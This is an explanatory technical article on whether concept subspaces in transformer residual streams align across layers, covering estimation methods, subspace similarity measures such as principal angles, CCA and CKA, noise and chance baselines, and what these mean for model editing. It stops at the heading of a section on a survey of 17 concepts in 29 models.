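# Whether concept subspaces align across transformer layers, and what that means for model editing

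## What a concept subspace is, and four ways two layers could share one

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these vectors, and the model uses the final vector at each position to predict the next token. Many recognisable concepts, such as positive sentiment or toxicity, correspond to directions in the vectors between input and output. For example, moving a vector along the sentiment direction tends to make the model write more cheerfully. Researchers can estimate such a direction separately at every layer. Whether the estimates from different layers agree matters for understanding transformers and for deciding where in a model to edit a concept.

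### The residual stream

Write h(l) for the vector at one token position after l layers. The next layer does not replace this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

F combines two steps that *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) writes out separately. The layer first adds the output of an attention step to the vector, then adds the output of a small feed-forward network applied to the updated vector. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, so F also depends on the vectors at those positions, which the shorthand leaves out.

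Because the rule applies at every layer, the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Layers "read" from it by linear projection and "write" to it by adding vectors. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

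The residual stream has no special axes. If you rotated the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave the same. But each layer adds its output to the stream, so the rotation would have to be the same at every layer. Such a rotation doesn't change the angle between a direction at layer 5 and a direction at layer 20, so it at least makes sense to ask about that angle.

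### From pairs of texts to a subspace

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace it to older word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The strong version, that models represent all features this way, has known counterexamples, while the weak version, that they represent some features this way, is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, location, feature and dataset. Location matters because the theoretical results cover only the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) likewise states the hypothesis for one fixed layer. The hypothesis doesn't imply that a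 concept keeps its direction from one layer to the next.

Researchers usually estimate a concept direction by the difference in means. They take n pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, and record the activations (the stream's values) at layer l, typically at the last token. Each pair gives a difference dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻). The average of these differences, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction at that layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses the same pairs at every layer but estimates each layer's direction independently. So when a paper describes a direction as "rotating" with depth, it is usually comparing separate estimates.

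A concept subspace takes more of the differences into account. Stack them as the rows of a matrix D and compute its singular value decomposition, D = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, ordered by how much of the total squared length of the differences each one captures. The span of the first k is the concept subspace. Suppose there are only two pairs, with differences (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). Their mean is (2, 0, 0), so the concept direction is the first axis. The decomposition returns the first axis too, with 80% of the squared length, and then the second axis with the other 20%, which the averaging had cancelled. (Some researchers subtract the mean before decomposing. The result then describes variation around the concept direction and may miss the direction itself.)

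One direction may not be enough to represent a concept. The differences between paired examples may point in different directions, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures as the average cosine between each difference and the mean vector. A low value means that the mean summarizes the differences poorly. Other concepts are not binary. For example, Lee and colleagues' counterexamples include models that place the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions.

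In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) show how such structure can arise. They trained a toy network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature per group was active at a time. After training, each group occupied its own five-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces were perpendicular. Huang and Hahn compare such a subspace to a program variable, which holds one value at a time.

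Zhao and colleagues start from a different problem, that the estimated vector changes with the data. They trained 1,000 classifiers per concept on resampled texts and described the resulting vectors with a Gaussian distribution. The spread of these vectors is weaker evidence than the circle that a concept has many dimensions, because resampling would scatter the estimates even if the concept had exactly one direction.

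### Four senses of alignment

Take a toy stream with three coordinates, and compare layer 5 with layer 20.

*Same-coordinates alignment* means that both layers hold the concept in the same subspace, with no transformation applied. For example, fear might lie along the first axis at both layer 5 and layer 20. We can test this for single directions with the cosine of the angle between them, and for subspaces with principal angles, the successive smallest angles between the two. Much work assumes this kind of alignment. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that researchers often move a direction from one layer to another unchanged simply because both streams have the same number of dimensions. They argue that such a transfer needs an explicit map between the layers.

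*Alignment up to a map* means that a linear map fitted between the two layers carries a concept's subspace in one layer onto its subspace in the other. Suppose that fear moves from the first axis to the second between the layers, and anger moves from the second to the third. For each concept, the cosine between its directions in the two layers is zero, but a single rotation accounts for both moves. Any single direction can be rotated onto any other, so the claim is trivially true for one concept. It becomes informative when a map fitted on some concepts also works on others.

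Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, ran that test with vectors for 201 mathematical concepts in four open-weight models. Gangloff fitted the map on three quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the vectors for the rest. For layers four apart, the predicted and actual vectors had cosines of 0.79–0.91, compared with 0.58–0.79 when the old vector was used without the map.

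*Relational alignment* means that the similarities among several concepts are the same at both layers, even if each concept's own direction has changed. Fear and anger might have a cosine of 0.6 at both layer 5 and layer 20, while the two layers' directions for fear have a cosine of only 0.1. Gangloff found something close to this. A concept's vectors at adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88–0.90, and the agreement decayed over ten or eleven layers, but the tables of similarities between all the concepts matched across layers at 0.98–0.99. Vectors built from randomly drawn texts drifted just as fast, which suggests that the drift comes from the stream and not from anything about mathematics. However, Gangloff used the same texts at every layer, so the layers share sampling noise, which can inflate both the match between the tables and the success of the map.

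*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports the same pattern for steering vectors (vectors added at run time to change behaviour) that make a model more or less inclined to take risks. One exception was a vector built from a risk-taking persona, whose versions at different layers kept a cosine of roughly 0.4–0.5 with each other across 14 to 16 layers.

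Relational alignment and alignment up to a map are closely related. A rotation preserves every cosine, so if one rotation maps all the concepts from one layer to the other, the relations between them stay the same. Conversely, if all the cosines match exactly, some rotation maps one layer's concepts onto the other's. A map that stretches some axes more than others changes the angles between concepts, so two layers can be aligned up to such a map without being relationally aligned.

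*Functional alignment* holds when changing each layer's activations along that layer's own direction has the same effect on the output. For example, pushing along the layer-5 fear direction at layer 5 would make the text as fearful as pushing along the layer-20 fear direction at layer 20.

Two layers can match in all three geometric senses and still differ in this fourth one. Suppose every concept sits in exactly the same place at layers 5 and 20, but the only component that turns fear into fearful text is in layer 10. Pushing the activations toward fear at layer 5 changes the output, but the same push at layer 20 has no effect because layer 10 has already run.

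Two layers can be functionally aligned even when all three other kinds of alignment fail. Suppose layer 20 adds to each concept's direction an arbitrary amount of a fourth coordinate that no later component reads. If there are enough concepts and the amounts follow no pattern, the directions no longer coincide, the cosines between them change, and no linear map fits them all. Pushing along these directions still produces the same output as before, provided the pushes are scaled so that the parts later components read are unchanged.

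Real models show versions of both. Gangloff compared the concept vector, which detects a concept in a text, with the "writing vector", the direction that most raises the probability of the concept's name. For mathematical concepts in a 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between them was between −0.06 and +0.11, mostly about what two unrelated directions would give. At the median, adding the writing vector promoted the name more than any other token in the vocabulary. Adding the concept vector ranked the name between 1,500th and 3,800th for concepts without an everyday name, and about 50th for emotions. Even if a detecting direction of this kind were identical across a model's layers, it would still be a poor way to control what the model writes. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, between the formation of a representation and its use.

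Different vectors can also have the same effect on a model's output, at least to first order. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) write the first-order effect of adding a vector v as Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. Adding any v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to v leaves that effect unchanged. They then built two steering vectors for each of five traits at the middle layer of two models, one by difference in means and one from the direction of greatest variance. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the steered texts differed little (Cohen's d below 0.27). The experiment compares vectors within one layer, so it bears on the cross-layer case only by analogy. It also compares the two steered outputs only with each other, so two vectors that both did almost nothing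 would give the same result. A cosine of −0.54 between vectors with supposedly equal effects makes that possibility hard to dismiss, though the first-order result doesn't depend on the experiment.

### What persists and what later layers add

The update rule gives a reason to expect same-coordinates alignment. Elhage and colleagues note that information a layer adds to the stream stays in its subspace unless another layer actively deletes it. Later layers also depend on it being there. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers in two language models, describes components that write features into small subspaces from which later layers read them. The later layer's reading matrix is fixed after training, so the feature has to be in the subspace that matrix reads from.

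There are also reasons for doubt. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free space in the crowded residual stream by reading information and writing its negative. Later layers also write new material about the same concept, and the concept may not be present at an early layer. Gangloff scored how well each layer's vectors separate texts about a concept from other texts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. At the last token, the score was 0.49–0.50 on the input vectors, 0.65–0.67 after one layer, and 0.72–0.79 from about a quarter of the depth to just before the end.

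But when Gangloff averaged over all the tokens of a text, the input vectors already scored 0.90–0.91. The concept was detectable from the words at the start, but the model took several layers to move that information to the last token. Whether a concept "exists" early on therefore depends on which tokens one reads. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues more broadly that concepts become separable over a range of layers, so a direction from the single best layer captures only one point in that process.

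Persistence and addition together can produce a surprisingly low cosine. Let the difference in means at an early layer be a·u, where u is the concept direction and a the length. Suppose that no later layer touches it, and that later layers add b·w, with w a unit vector perpendicular to u. (Only additions that differ between texts with and without the concept count here. The rest cancels in the subtraction.) The late difference is a·u + b·w, its length is √(a² + b²), and the cosine between the old and new directions is

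cos = a / √(a² + b²), which gives b/a = √(1/cos² − 1)

An addition as long as the original component brings the cosine down to 0.71, and one 1.7 times as long brings it down to 0.5. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry reports an average cosine of 0.285 between the start and the end of the stretches in which concepts form, far below the 0.970 that estimation noise alone would allow. In the formula, a cosine of 0.285 means that b is about 3.4 times a. The old component could therefore still be fully intact in the stream, even though a cosine this low looks like near-total replacement.

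A cosine of 0.285 is compatible with other histories too. If later layers erase half of the old component and add 1.7a of new material, the cosine is again 0.285. The cosine discards length, which would distinguish these histories. If the old component persists untouched, the late difference still has a component of length a along u and is about 3.5 times as long as the early one. After a pure rotation, the difference keeps its length, but its component along u shrinks to 0.285a. Even an intact component may have less effect in later layers, because the stream tends to grow and layers normalise it before using it.

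*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) tested small 12-layer models to see whether their layers add to the residual stream or rotate it. The stream as a whole changed mainly by addition. Over the last few layers, the best-fitting rotation explained 38% of the change, 64% of the resulting state was new content, and the stream's length grew by a factor of 1.74. The concept directions, however, rotated together by about 29° per layer. A rotation estimated from ordinary token vectors, with no concept data, predicted their arrangement in the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming they hadn't moved.

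These findings can be reconciled. Oskin approximates what a layer adds by a linear function of what is already in the stream, and the part of that function that produces turning always adds something perpendicular to its input. For one layer, this is exactly the calculation above, with b about 0.55 times a for a turn of 29°. Over many layers, the original component is no longer guaranteed to survive, because a later layer's response to the new component may cancel part of it. So the formula gives the smallest addition that could explain a low cosine if the original survived, but it doesn't establish that the original did survive.

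### What an editor needs to know

Model editing is a targeted change to a model's weights or activations, meant to alter one concept or fact and leave the rest intact. It includes adding a steering vector at run time, ablation (removing the activation's component along a direction or subspace), and permanent weight changes. Most of these methods need a direction or subspace, so anyone editing more than one layer must choose between one basis for all layers and a separate basis for each.

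Under same-coordinates alignment, one basis is enough for every layer. If the early and late directions have a cosine of 0.285, however, either is a poor substitute for the other, at least geometrically, because ablating one at the other's layer leaves 96% of the length of the concept difference. Pooling every layer's directions into one large subspace would cover them all, but five directions from each of 32 layers could add up to 160 dimensions, and removing those at every layer would also remove dimensions that other concepts use. If the layers align up to a map, the editor can keep one basis and use the map to transport it between layers. Relational alignment alone doesn't provide a basis, but it suggests that an edit will disturb the same neighbouring concepts at whichever layer it is made.

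Functional alignment could make editing a single direction work even when the geometry suggests it would fail. If later layers compute their additions from the early component, ablating it early may stop them from writing the remaining 96%. The angles can't show whether that happens, so an editor has to intervene and look at the output.

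## How to measure the similarity of two subspaces

A single cosine describes the angle between two directions. Comparing two subspaces takes more than one cosine, because they can share one direction exactly and be perpendicular in another.

### Principal angles

Let A and B be two k-dimensional concept subspaces of the residual stream, one from layer 5 and one from layer 20. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in A and a unit vector in B. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors that are perpendicular to the ones already used from their own subspace. This gives k angles, θ₁ ≤ … ≤ θₖ, all between 0° and 90°.

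The search reduces to one matrix calculation. Put an orthonormal basis of A into the columns of a matrix U and one of B into the columns of V. Every unit vector in A has the form Ux for some unit vector x, every unit vector in B has the form Vy, and their dot product is xᵀ(UᵀV)y. The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of UᵀV, and the perpendicularity conditions produce the other singular values in descending order. So

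cos θᵢ = σᵢ(UᵀV)

For example, let A be span(e₁, e₂) and let B be span(e₁, cos 60° e₂ + sin 60° e₃), where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the first three axes. Then UᵀV has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°. The two planes share the first axis, and one is rotated 60° from the other around it.

Principal angles fully describe the relative position of two subspaces of equal dimension. Ye and Lim (2014) state this as a theorem in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*: any distance that stays the same when both subspaces rotate together must be a function of these angles. However, the angles don't capture the sign of a direction. Two opposite vectors span the same line, so their principal angle is zero, even though they would push the model in opposite directions as steering vectors.

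### One number from several angles

Four summaries are common:

- geodesic (or Grassmann) distance = √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²), with the angles in radians
- chordal distance = √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ)
- mean cosine = (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ) / k
- mean squared cosine = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

For the two planes above, they come to 1.047, 0.866, 0.75 and 0.625.

The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path from A to B through the space of all k-dimensional subspaces. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) uses it to compare concepts that each occupy several dimensions, mostly in image models. The chordal distance is, up to a factor of √2, the straight-line distance between the projection matrices UUᵀ and VVᵀ. Because sin²θ = 1 − cos²θ, the squared chordal distance equals k times (1 − mean squared cosine), so the chordal distance and the mean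 squared cosine can each be computed from the other.

For model editing, the mean squared cosine is the easiest measure to interpret. It is the share of squared length that a vector from A keeps, on average, when you project it onto B. In the example, ablating B would remove, on average, 62.5% of the squared length of a vector in A.

It is safer to report all the principal angles between two subspaces, because any single number leaves out some information about them. Huang, Qiu and Calderbank (2015), in *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification*, compare a pair of planes at angles of 0° and 90° with a pair at 45° and 45°. Both pairs have a chordal distance of 1 and a mean squared cosine of 0.5. But the mean cosines are 0.5 and 0.71, and the geodesic distances are 1.57 and 1.11, so by those measures the second pair is closer. Ablating one plane of the first pair completely removes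 one direction in the other plane and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged. In the second pair, every direction in the other plane keeps half its squared length. The difference also affected classification. When the data lay very close to the planes, errors fell faster for the 45° pair, while with a lot of noise the planes within each pair were about equally hard to tell apart.

The same name can also refer to different formulas. *Grassmannian Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses "chordal distance" for a formula with the sines of half the angles, which gives 0.707 instead of 0.866 for the example.

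If A has k dimensions and B has more, there are only k principal angles. Ye and Lim define the distance in this case as the distance from A to the nearest k-dimensional subspace inside B, so it is zero whenever B contains A. Qian, Expert and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning*, note the extreme case, in which one subspace fills the whole space and its distance to every other is trivially zero. The mean squared cosine also depends on how unequal dimensions are handled, because the sum can be divided by either dimension. Suppose the layer-5 concept is a single direction inside a five-dimensional layer-20 subspace. Dividing the sum of squared cosines by the smaller dimension gives 1, and dividing by the larger gives 0.2. The first figure is relevant to whether ablating the larger subspace would remove the direction, and the second to whether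 the two subspaces are interchangeable.

### The chance level

Even unrelated subspaces overlap a little. To see how much, fix A and draw B at random, with every orientation equally likely. (The standard recipe, which *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) describes, is to fill a d × k matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and take the span of its columns.) Now take any unit vector in A and write it in an orthonormal basis of the whole space whose first k members span B. Its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an expected value of 1/d. The part inside B therefore has an expected squared length of k/d. Averaging over a basis of A gives

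expected mean squared cosine = k/d

This is exact for every k and d.

The mean cosine requires the full distribution of the angles. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derives it in the limit where k and d grow together. When k is much smaller than d, Aubrun's formula simplifies to a quarter circle: the cosines c have a density proportional to √(4k/d − c²) between 0 and 2√(k/d). The mean of that distribution is

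8/(3π) · √(k/d) ≈ 0.85 · √(k/d)

For k = 1 the limit doesn't apply, but the answer is close: two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.80/√d.

In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random five-dimensional subspaces have a mean squared cosine of 0.0012 and a mean cosine of about 0.03. For random 160-dimensional subspaces, a size that can result from pooling every layer, the mean cosine is about 0.17 and the largest is about 0.39. Someone who reported only the largest cosine could mistake chance for partial alignment.

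A random orientation is also a lenient baseline, because real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions. A stricter baseline keeps the real activations and shuffles the labels that mark which texts contain the concept. Shuffling separately for each layer shows how much overlap arises just because both layers vary mostly in the same few dimensions. Using the same shuffle at both layers shows how well the residual stream preserves an arbitrary difference between two groups of texts. Gangloff used vectors from randomly drawn texts for this purpose.

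### The noise floor

Two estimates of the same direction at the same layer won't match perfectly either. To find out how well they match, split the text pairs into two halves, estimate the direction from each half, and take the cosine between the results. This split-half similarity is the noise floor. (It is a floor for distances. For similarities it acts as a ceiling.)

Suppose the true difference in means has length m, and each half-sample estimate adds independent noise with an expected squared length of s². The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true difference, so the cosine between the two halves is about

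r = m² / (m² + s²)

In high dimensions, s² can be large even when the noise in each coordinate is tiny. Suppose m = 1 and the difference for a single pair of texts has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. The squared length of the noise is then about 41 for one pair and 0.82 for the average of 50 pairs. If 100 pairs are split in half and each half is used to estimate the same concept direction, r between the two estimates is only 0.55.

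The full sample has half as much noise variance as each half, so its reliability rises to 2r/(1 + r), or 0.71 here. If researchers use different texts for the two layers, the noise is independent and the observed cosine is roughly the true cosine multiplied by √(r₅ · r₂₀), where r₅ and r₂₀ are the reliabilities at the two layers. With both at 0.71, an observed cosine of 0.65 would mean a true cosine of about 0.92. If they use the same texts for both layers, as most do, the shared noise can push the observed cosine above √(r₅ · r₂₀), the approximate maximum under independent noise. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the layer-5 direction from one half of the texts and the layer-20 direction from the other.

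Subspace comparisons have a noise floor that depends on k, the number of dimensions kept. If a concept occupies two dimensions and the researcher keeps five, the last three are mostly noise. Subspaces estimated from two halves of the data at the same layer would then have a mean squared cosine of about 0.4.

A cross-layer similarity therefore means little without both a noise floor and a chance level. Henry's average cosine of 0.285 is far below its noise floor of 0.970, so the direction changes between layers. But it is also more than ten times the chance level for single directions in a stream of a few thousand dimensions, so some of the direction persists. If the noise floor were 0.3, the same 0.285 would be consistent with no change.

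### Comparing whole layers or sets of concepts

Principal angles between concept subspaces test same-coordinates alignment, while other measures compare everything two layers represent. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n texts and one column for each of the d coordinates of layer 5, and let Y be the same for layer 20, with each column centred on zero. The rows can instead be concept directions. This choice matters because a concept that accounts for a thousandth of a layer's variance could change to any direction without visibly affecting a score computed over ordinary texts.

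**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the texts, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) writes the usual summaries of CCA as the mean cosine and mean squared cosine between two subspaces. These are the formulas above, applied to the column spaces of X and Y, which lie in the n-dimensional space of texts and not in the residual stream. Multiplying X by any invertible matrix mixes its columns but doesn't change their span, so the CCA score stays the same. CCA can therefore test whether two layers align up to a map, but not whether they use the same coordinates.

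CCA fails completely when there are too few texts. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are texts, its column space can fill the whole space of texts, and any two layers that fill it match perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure with CCA's invariance has this problem. Unrelated layers can still look similar when there are more texts than dimensions. By the k/d rule, two unrelated layers with 4,096 dimensions each would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.41 on 10,000 texts.

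**SVCCA** (singular vector CCA) first reduces each layer to its highest-variance dimensions, usually enough to retain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. This removes noisy low-variance dimensions, along with any concept that lies in them. A general linear map can change which dimensions have the most variance, so SVCCA scores are reliably unchanged only by rotations, uniform rescaling and shifts.

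**Procrustes distance** is what remains after the best rotation or reflection Q has brought one layer as close as possible to the other:

min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

The Procrustes distance depends on scale. If layer 20's matrix were a rotated copy of layer 5's matrix X, scaled up by a factor of 1.74, the distance would be 0.74 times the norm of X, so comparisons across depth should normalise both matrices first. With Q fixed to the identity, the formula measures how closely the two matrices match in the same coordinates, and the improvement from the best Q shows how much of the difference a rotation explains. But when the rows are a handful of concept directions, a close fit is almost as uninformative as for a single concept. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and some rotation carries any set of perpendicular unit vectors onto any other set of the same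 size.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. It tabulates the similarities between all pairs of rows at each layer, then correlates the two layers' tables. If the rows are concept directions, RSA directly tests relational alignment, like Gangloff's comparison of similarity tables. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that the transformations RSA ignores depend on the similarity measure used in the tables. With cosines, it ignores rotations and uniform rescaling. The original version used Pearson correlations between rows, which subtract each row's average over the coordinates. Rotation changes that average and therefore the score.

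**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** also compares two tables, this time of dot products between the centred rows, by taking the cosine between the tables as if each were one long vector. For the linear version this equals

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA ignores rotations, uniform rescaling and shifts, but not maps that stretch some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances deliberately. They argue that the scale of a direction carries information, because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions.

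| Measure | Changes that don't affect it | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Principal angles in the stream | Change of basis within a subspace; one rotation applied to both layers | Same-coordinates alignment |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map of either layer; shifts | Alignment up to a map |
| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform rescaling and shift of either layer | Alignment up to a map, within the high-variance dimensions |
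| Procrustes, after normalising | Rotation and uniform rescaling of either layer | Alignment up to a rotation |
| RSA with cosines | Rotation and uniform rescaling of either layer | Relational alignment |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling and shift of either layer | Relational alignment, weighted towards high variance |

None of these measures tests functional alignment. Klabunde and colleagues make the same point about comparing separate models, and add that a measure may miss the difference that matters for behaviour.

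### The choice of inner product

Every cosine depends on an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and determines which vectors count as perpendicular. The dot product, which treats all coordinates equally, is one option among several. Yao and colleagues point out that none of the usual statements of the linear representation hypothesis needs an inner product, but much of the evidence for it does. A difference in means, for example, doesn't require one, but ranking directions by the variance they explain does, as does any statement about angles.

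Whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that activations vary equally in every direction, can change whether two concept directions count as aligned. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the concept directions at two layers are proportional to (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their plain cosine is 0.98. After whitening, the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. In general, the whitened cosine replaces uᵀv with uᵀΣ⁻¹v, both in the dot product and in the lengths, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

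Whitening each layer with its own covariance applies a different map to each, so the result no longer tests whether the subspaces align in the same coordinates. Using a covariance pooled over both layers avoids this. Whitening also magnifies the directions with the least variance, where noise can easily exceed the signal, and Σ has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Klabunde and colleagues describe a compromise, a partial-whitening metric with a setting α between 0 and 1. The metric ignores differences in rotation, shift and overall scale at α = 1, and at α = 0 it whitens both layers fully and, like CCA, ignores any invertible linear map between them.

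Park and colleagues proposed a different inner product, based on the model's outputs. The model scores each possible next token y by the dot product of its final vector with a fixed vector γ(y), the token's unembedding. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely of each other, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarises the proposal, a causal inner product is one under which the unembedding directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. The practical version uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, Cov(γ):

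⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes that this is the same as whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking plain dot products.

A model's outputs don't determine its geometry. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one can multiply the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix and the final vectors by the inverse of its transpose without changing any output probability. But this can change the cosines between vectors.

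Directions in the final activations therefore need the inner product uᵀ Cov(γ) v, which uses the inverse matrix, because they transform in the opposite way. Yao and colleagues similarly distinguish a steering vector, which is a displacement of the activations, from a probe, which is a set of weights for reading a concept from them. The two look alike in code, but a cosine between a probe at one layer and a steering vector at another has no meaning until one picks an inner product.

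The causal inner product is defined for the final layer, so using it at layer 5 assumes that the geometry there already matches that of the outputs. The plain dot product may also be better than the theory suggests. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in LLaMA-2 it partly captures meaning, although nothing in the training objective favours it over other inner products. Normalisation is another reason to take the dot product seriously within the residual stream, because it divides each vector by its Euclidean length, which a general stretch of the space would change.

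The choice between a plain and a whitened cosine can depend on the editing operation. Standard ablation subtracts u(uᵀh) from each activation h, using plain dot products, so the plain cosine between u and another direction determines exactly how much of that direction survives, whatever the "true" geometry of the concepts. A whitened cosine is more informative about how well one layer's direction would separate texts at another layer, because the separation depends on how much the activations vary along that direction.

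### A few dominant dimensions

The residual stream often has a few dimensions with far larger values than the rest. If these values are nearly constant, they push the cosines between raw activations towards 1. For example, two activations that share a component of length 5 and have orthogonal remainders of length 1 have a cosine of 0.96. Taking a difference in means cancels a constant component, so concept directions computed this way don't have this problem.

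A dominant dimension that varies between texts can still distort a difference in means. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30, and a researcher estimates a concept direction from 100 pairs of unrelated texts. The error in that coordinate is typically about 4.2. If the true difference in means has length 2, the error is larger than the true difference. If the same texts produce the same error at another layer, the two estimates will have a cosine of about 0.82 even if the true directions are perpendicular. The split-half test would reveal this, because the error would change from one half to the other.

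Dominant dimensions also raise the similarity expected by chance. If there is one such coordinate among 4,096 and the others each have a standard deviation of 1, two directions computed from separately shuffled labels have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.14. It would be 0.016 if all coordinates varied equally.

CKA is especially sensitive to high-variance directions, because it weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances. For example, two layers might each have one direction with a variance of 100 and a hundred directions with a variance of 1, and share only the first. Half of each layer's variance and 100 of its 101 dimensions are then unrelated to the other layer. CKA is still 0.99, while the mean squared canonical correlation is about 0.01. Both numbers are correct, but neither can be used to locate a concept from one of the smaller directions in the other layer.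 Repeating the comparison without the dominant dimensions takes little compute and shows how much they affect the result.

### Recent criticism

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA and similar scores rise with a network's width even when the representations are unrelated. This baseline grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples. For unrelated activations that vary equally in all directions, CKA works out to about d/(n + d), so two layers with 4,096 dimensions would score 0.80 on 1,000 texts. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, which lowers the score but doesn't remove the bias. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also lists spurious similarity as a known problem with CKA, and adds that measuring only some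 of a network's neurons distorts both CKA and SVCCA.

The second bias that Gröger and colleagues identify comes from searching over layers. Many studies compute a score for every pair of layers and report the best one. The maximum of many noisy scores is higher than their average, and it rises with the number of pairs. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of distinct layers, so the highest-scoring pair will look more similar than the rest even if all the true similarities are equal.

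Their remedy is to shuffle which row of X is paired with which row of Y, recompute the score many times, and set the zero point near the top of the shuffled scores. If the reported result is a maximum over layers, each shuffled score must also be a maximum over layers. Gröger and colleagues used this method to test the claim that models converge on a common representation as they grow. Most of the apparent convergence in CKA disappeared, but the overlap in which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

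Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself create a trend. The chance level of a maximum over layers depends on the effective dimension of the representations, which differs between models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a positive trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85), and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its sign. They also argue that measures disagree partly because some are stricter than others. For example, changing all distances while preserving their order keeps every nearest neighbour the same but can lower CKA. Whether models converge globally remains open, but the dispute is a good reason to choose the layers before looking at the scores.

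Better estimators help only partly. Klabunde and colleagues recommend unbiased estimates of the quantities in CKA's formula, particularly when there are fewer texts than dimensions. But CKA is a ratio, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA itself has no unbiased estimator and that measures normalised by scale need more samples to reach the same accuracy.

Shuffling the rows gives a very weak baseline for layers of the same model. Layer 20 computes its vectors from those of layer 5, so the two sets are certain to be related, and scoring above the shuffled baseline only confirms this. Comparisons with arbitrary groups of texts and with the split-half noise floor are more demanding.

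## Seventeen concepts followed through 29 models

The average cosine of 0.285 in the earlier examples comes from a survey of 17 concepts in 29 language models by Henry, an independent researcher. He calls a range of layers in which a concept becomes separable a Concept Allocation Zone, and the record of the concept's direction across that range a Geometric Evolution Map. He first released his papers in May 2026. In the August 2026 versions, he withdrew many of their claims, including that one particular layer after each zone is an especially good place to ablate a concept. The finding that directions change a great deal between layers still stands, but the size of the change depends on how one divides up a model's depth.

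### The texts and the models

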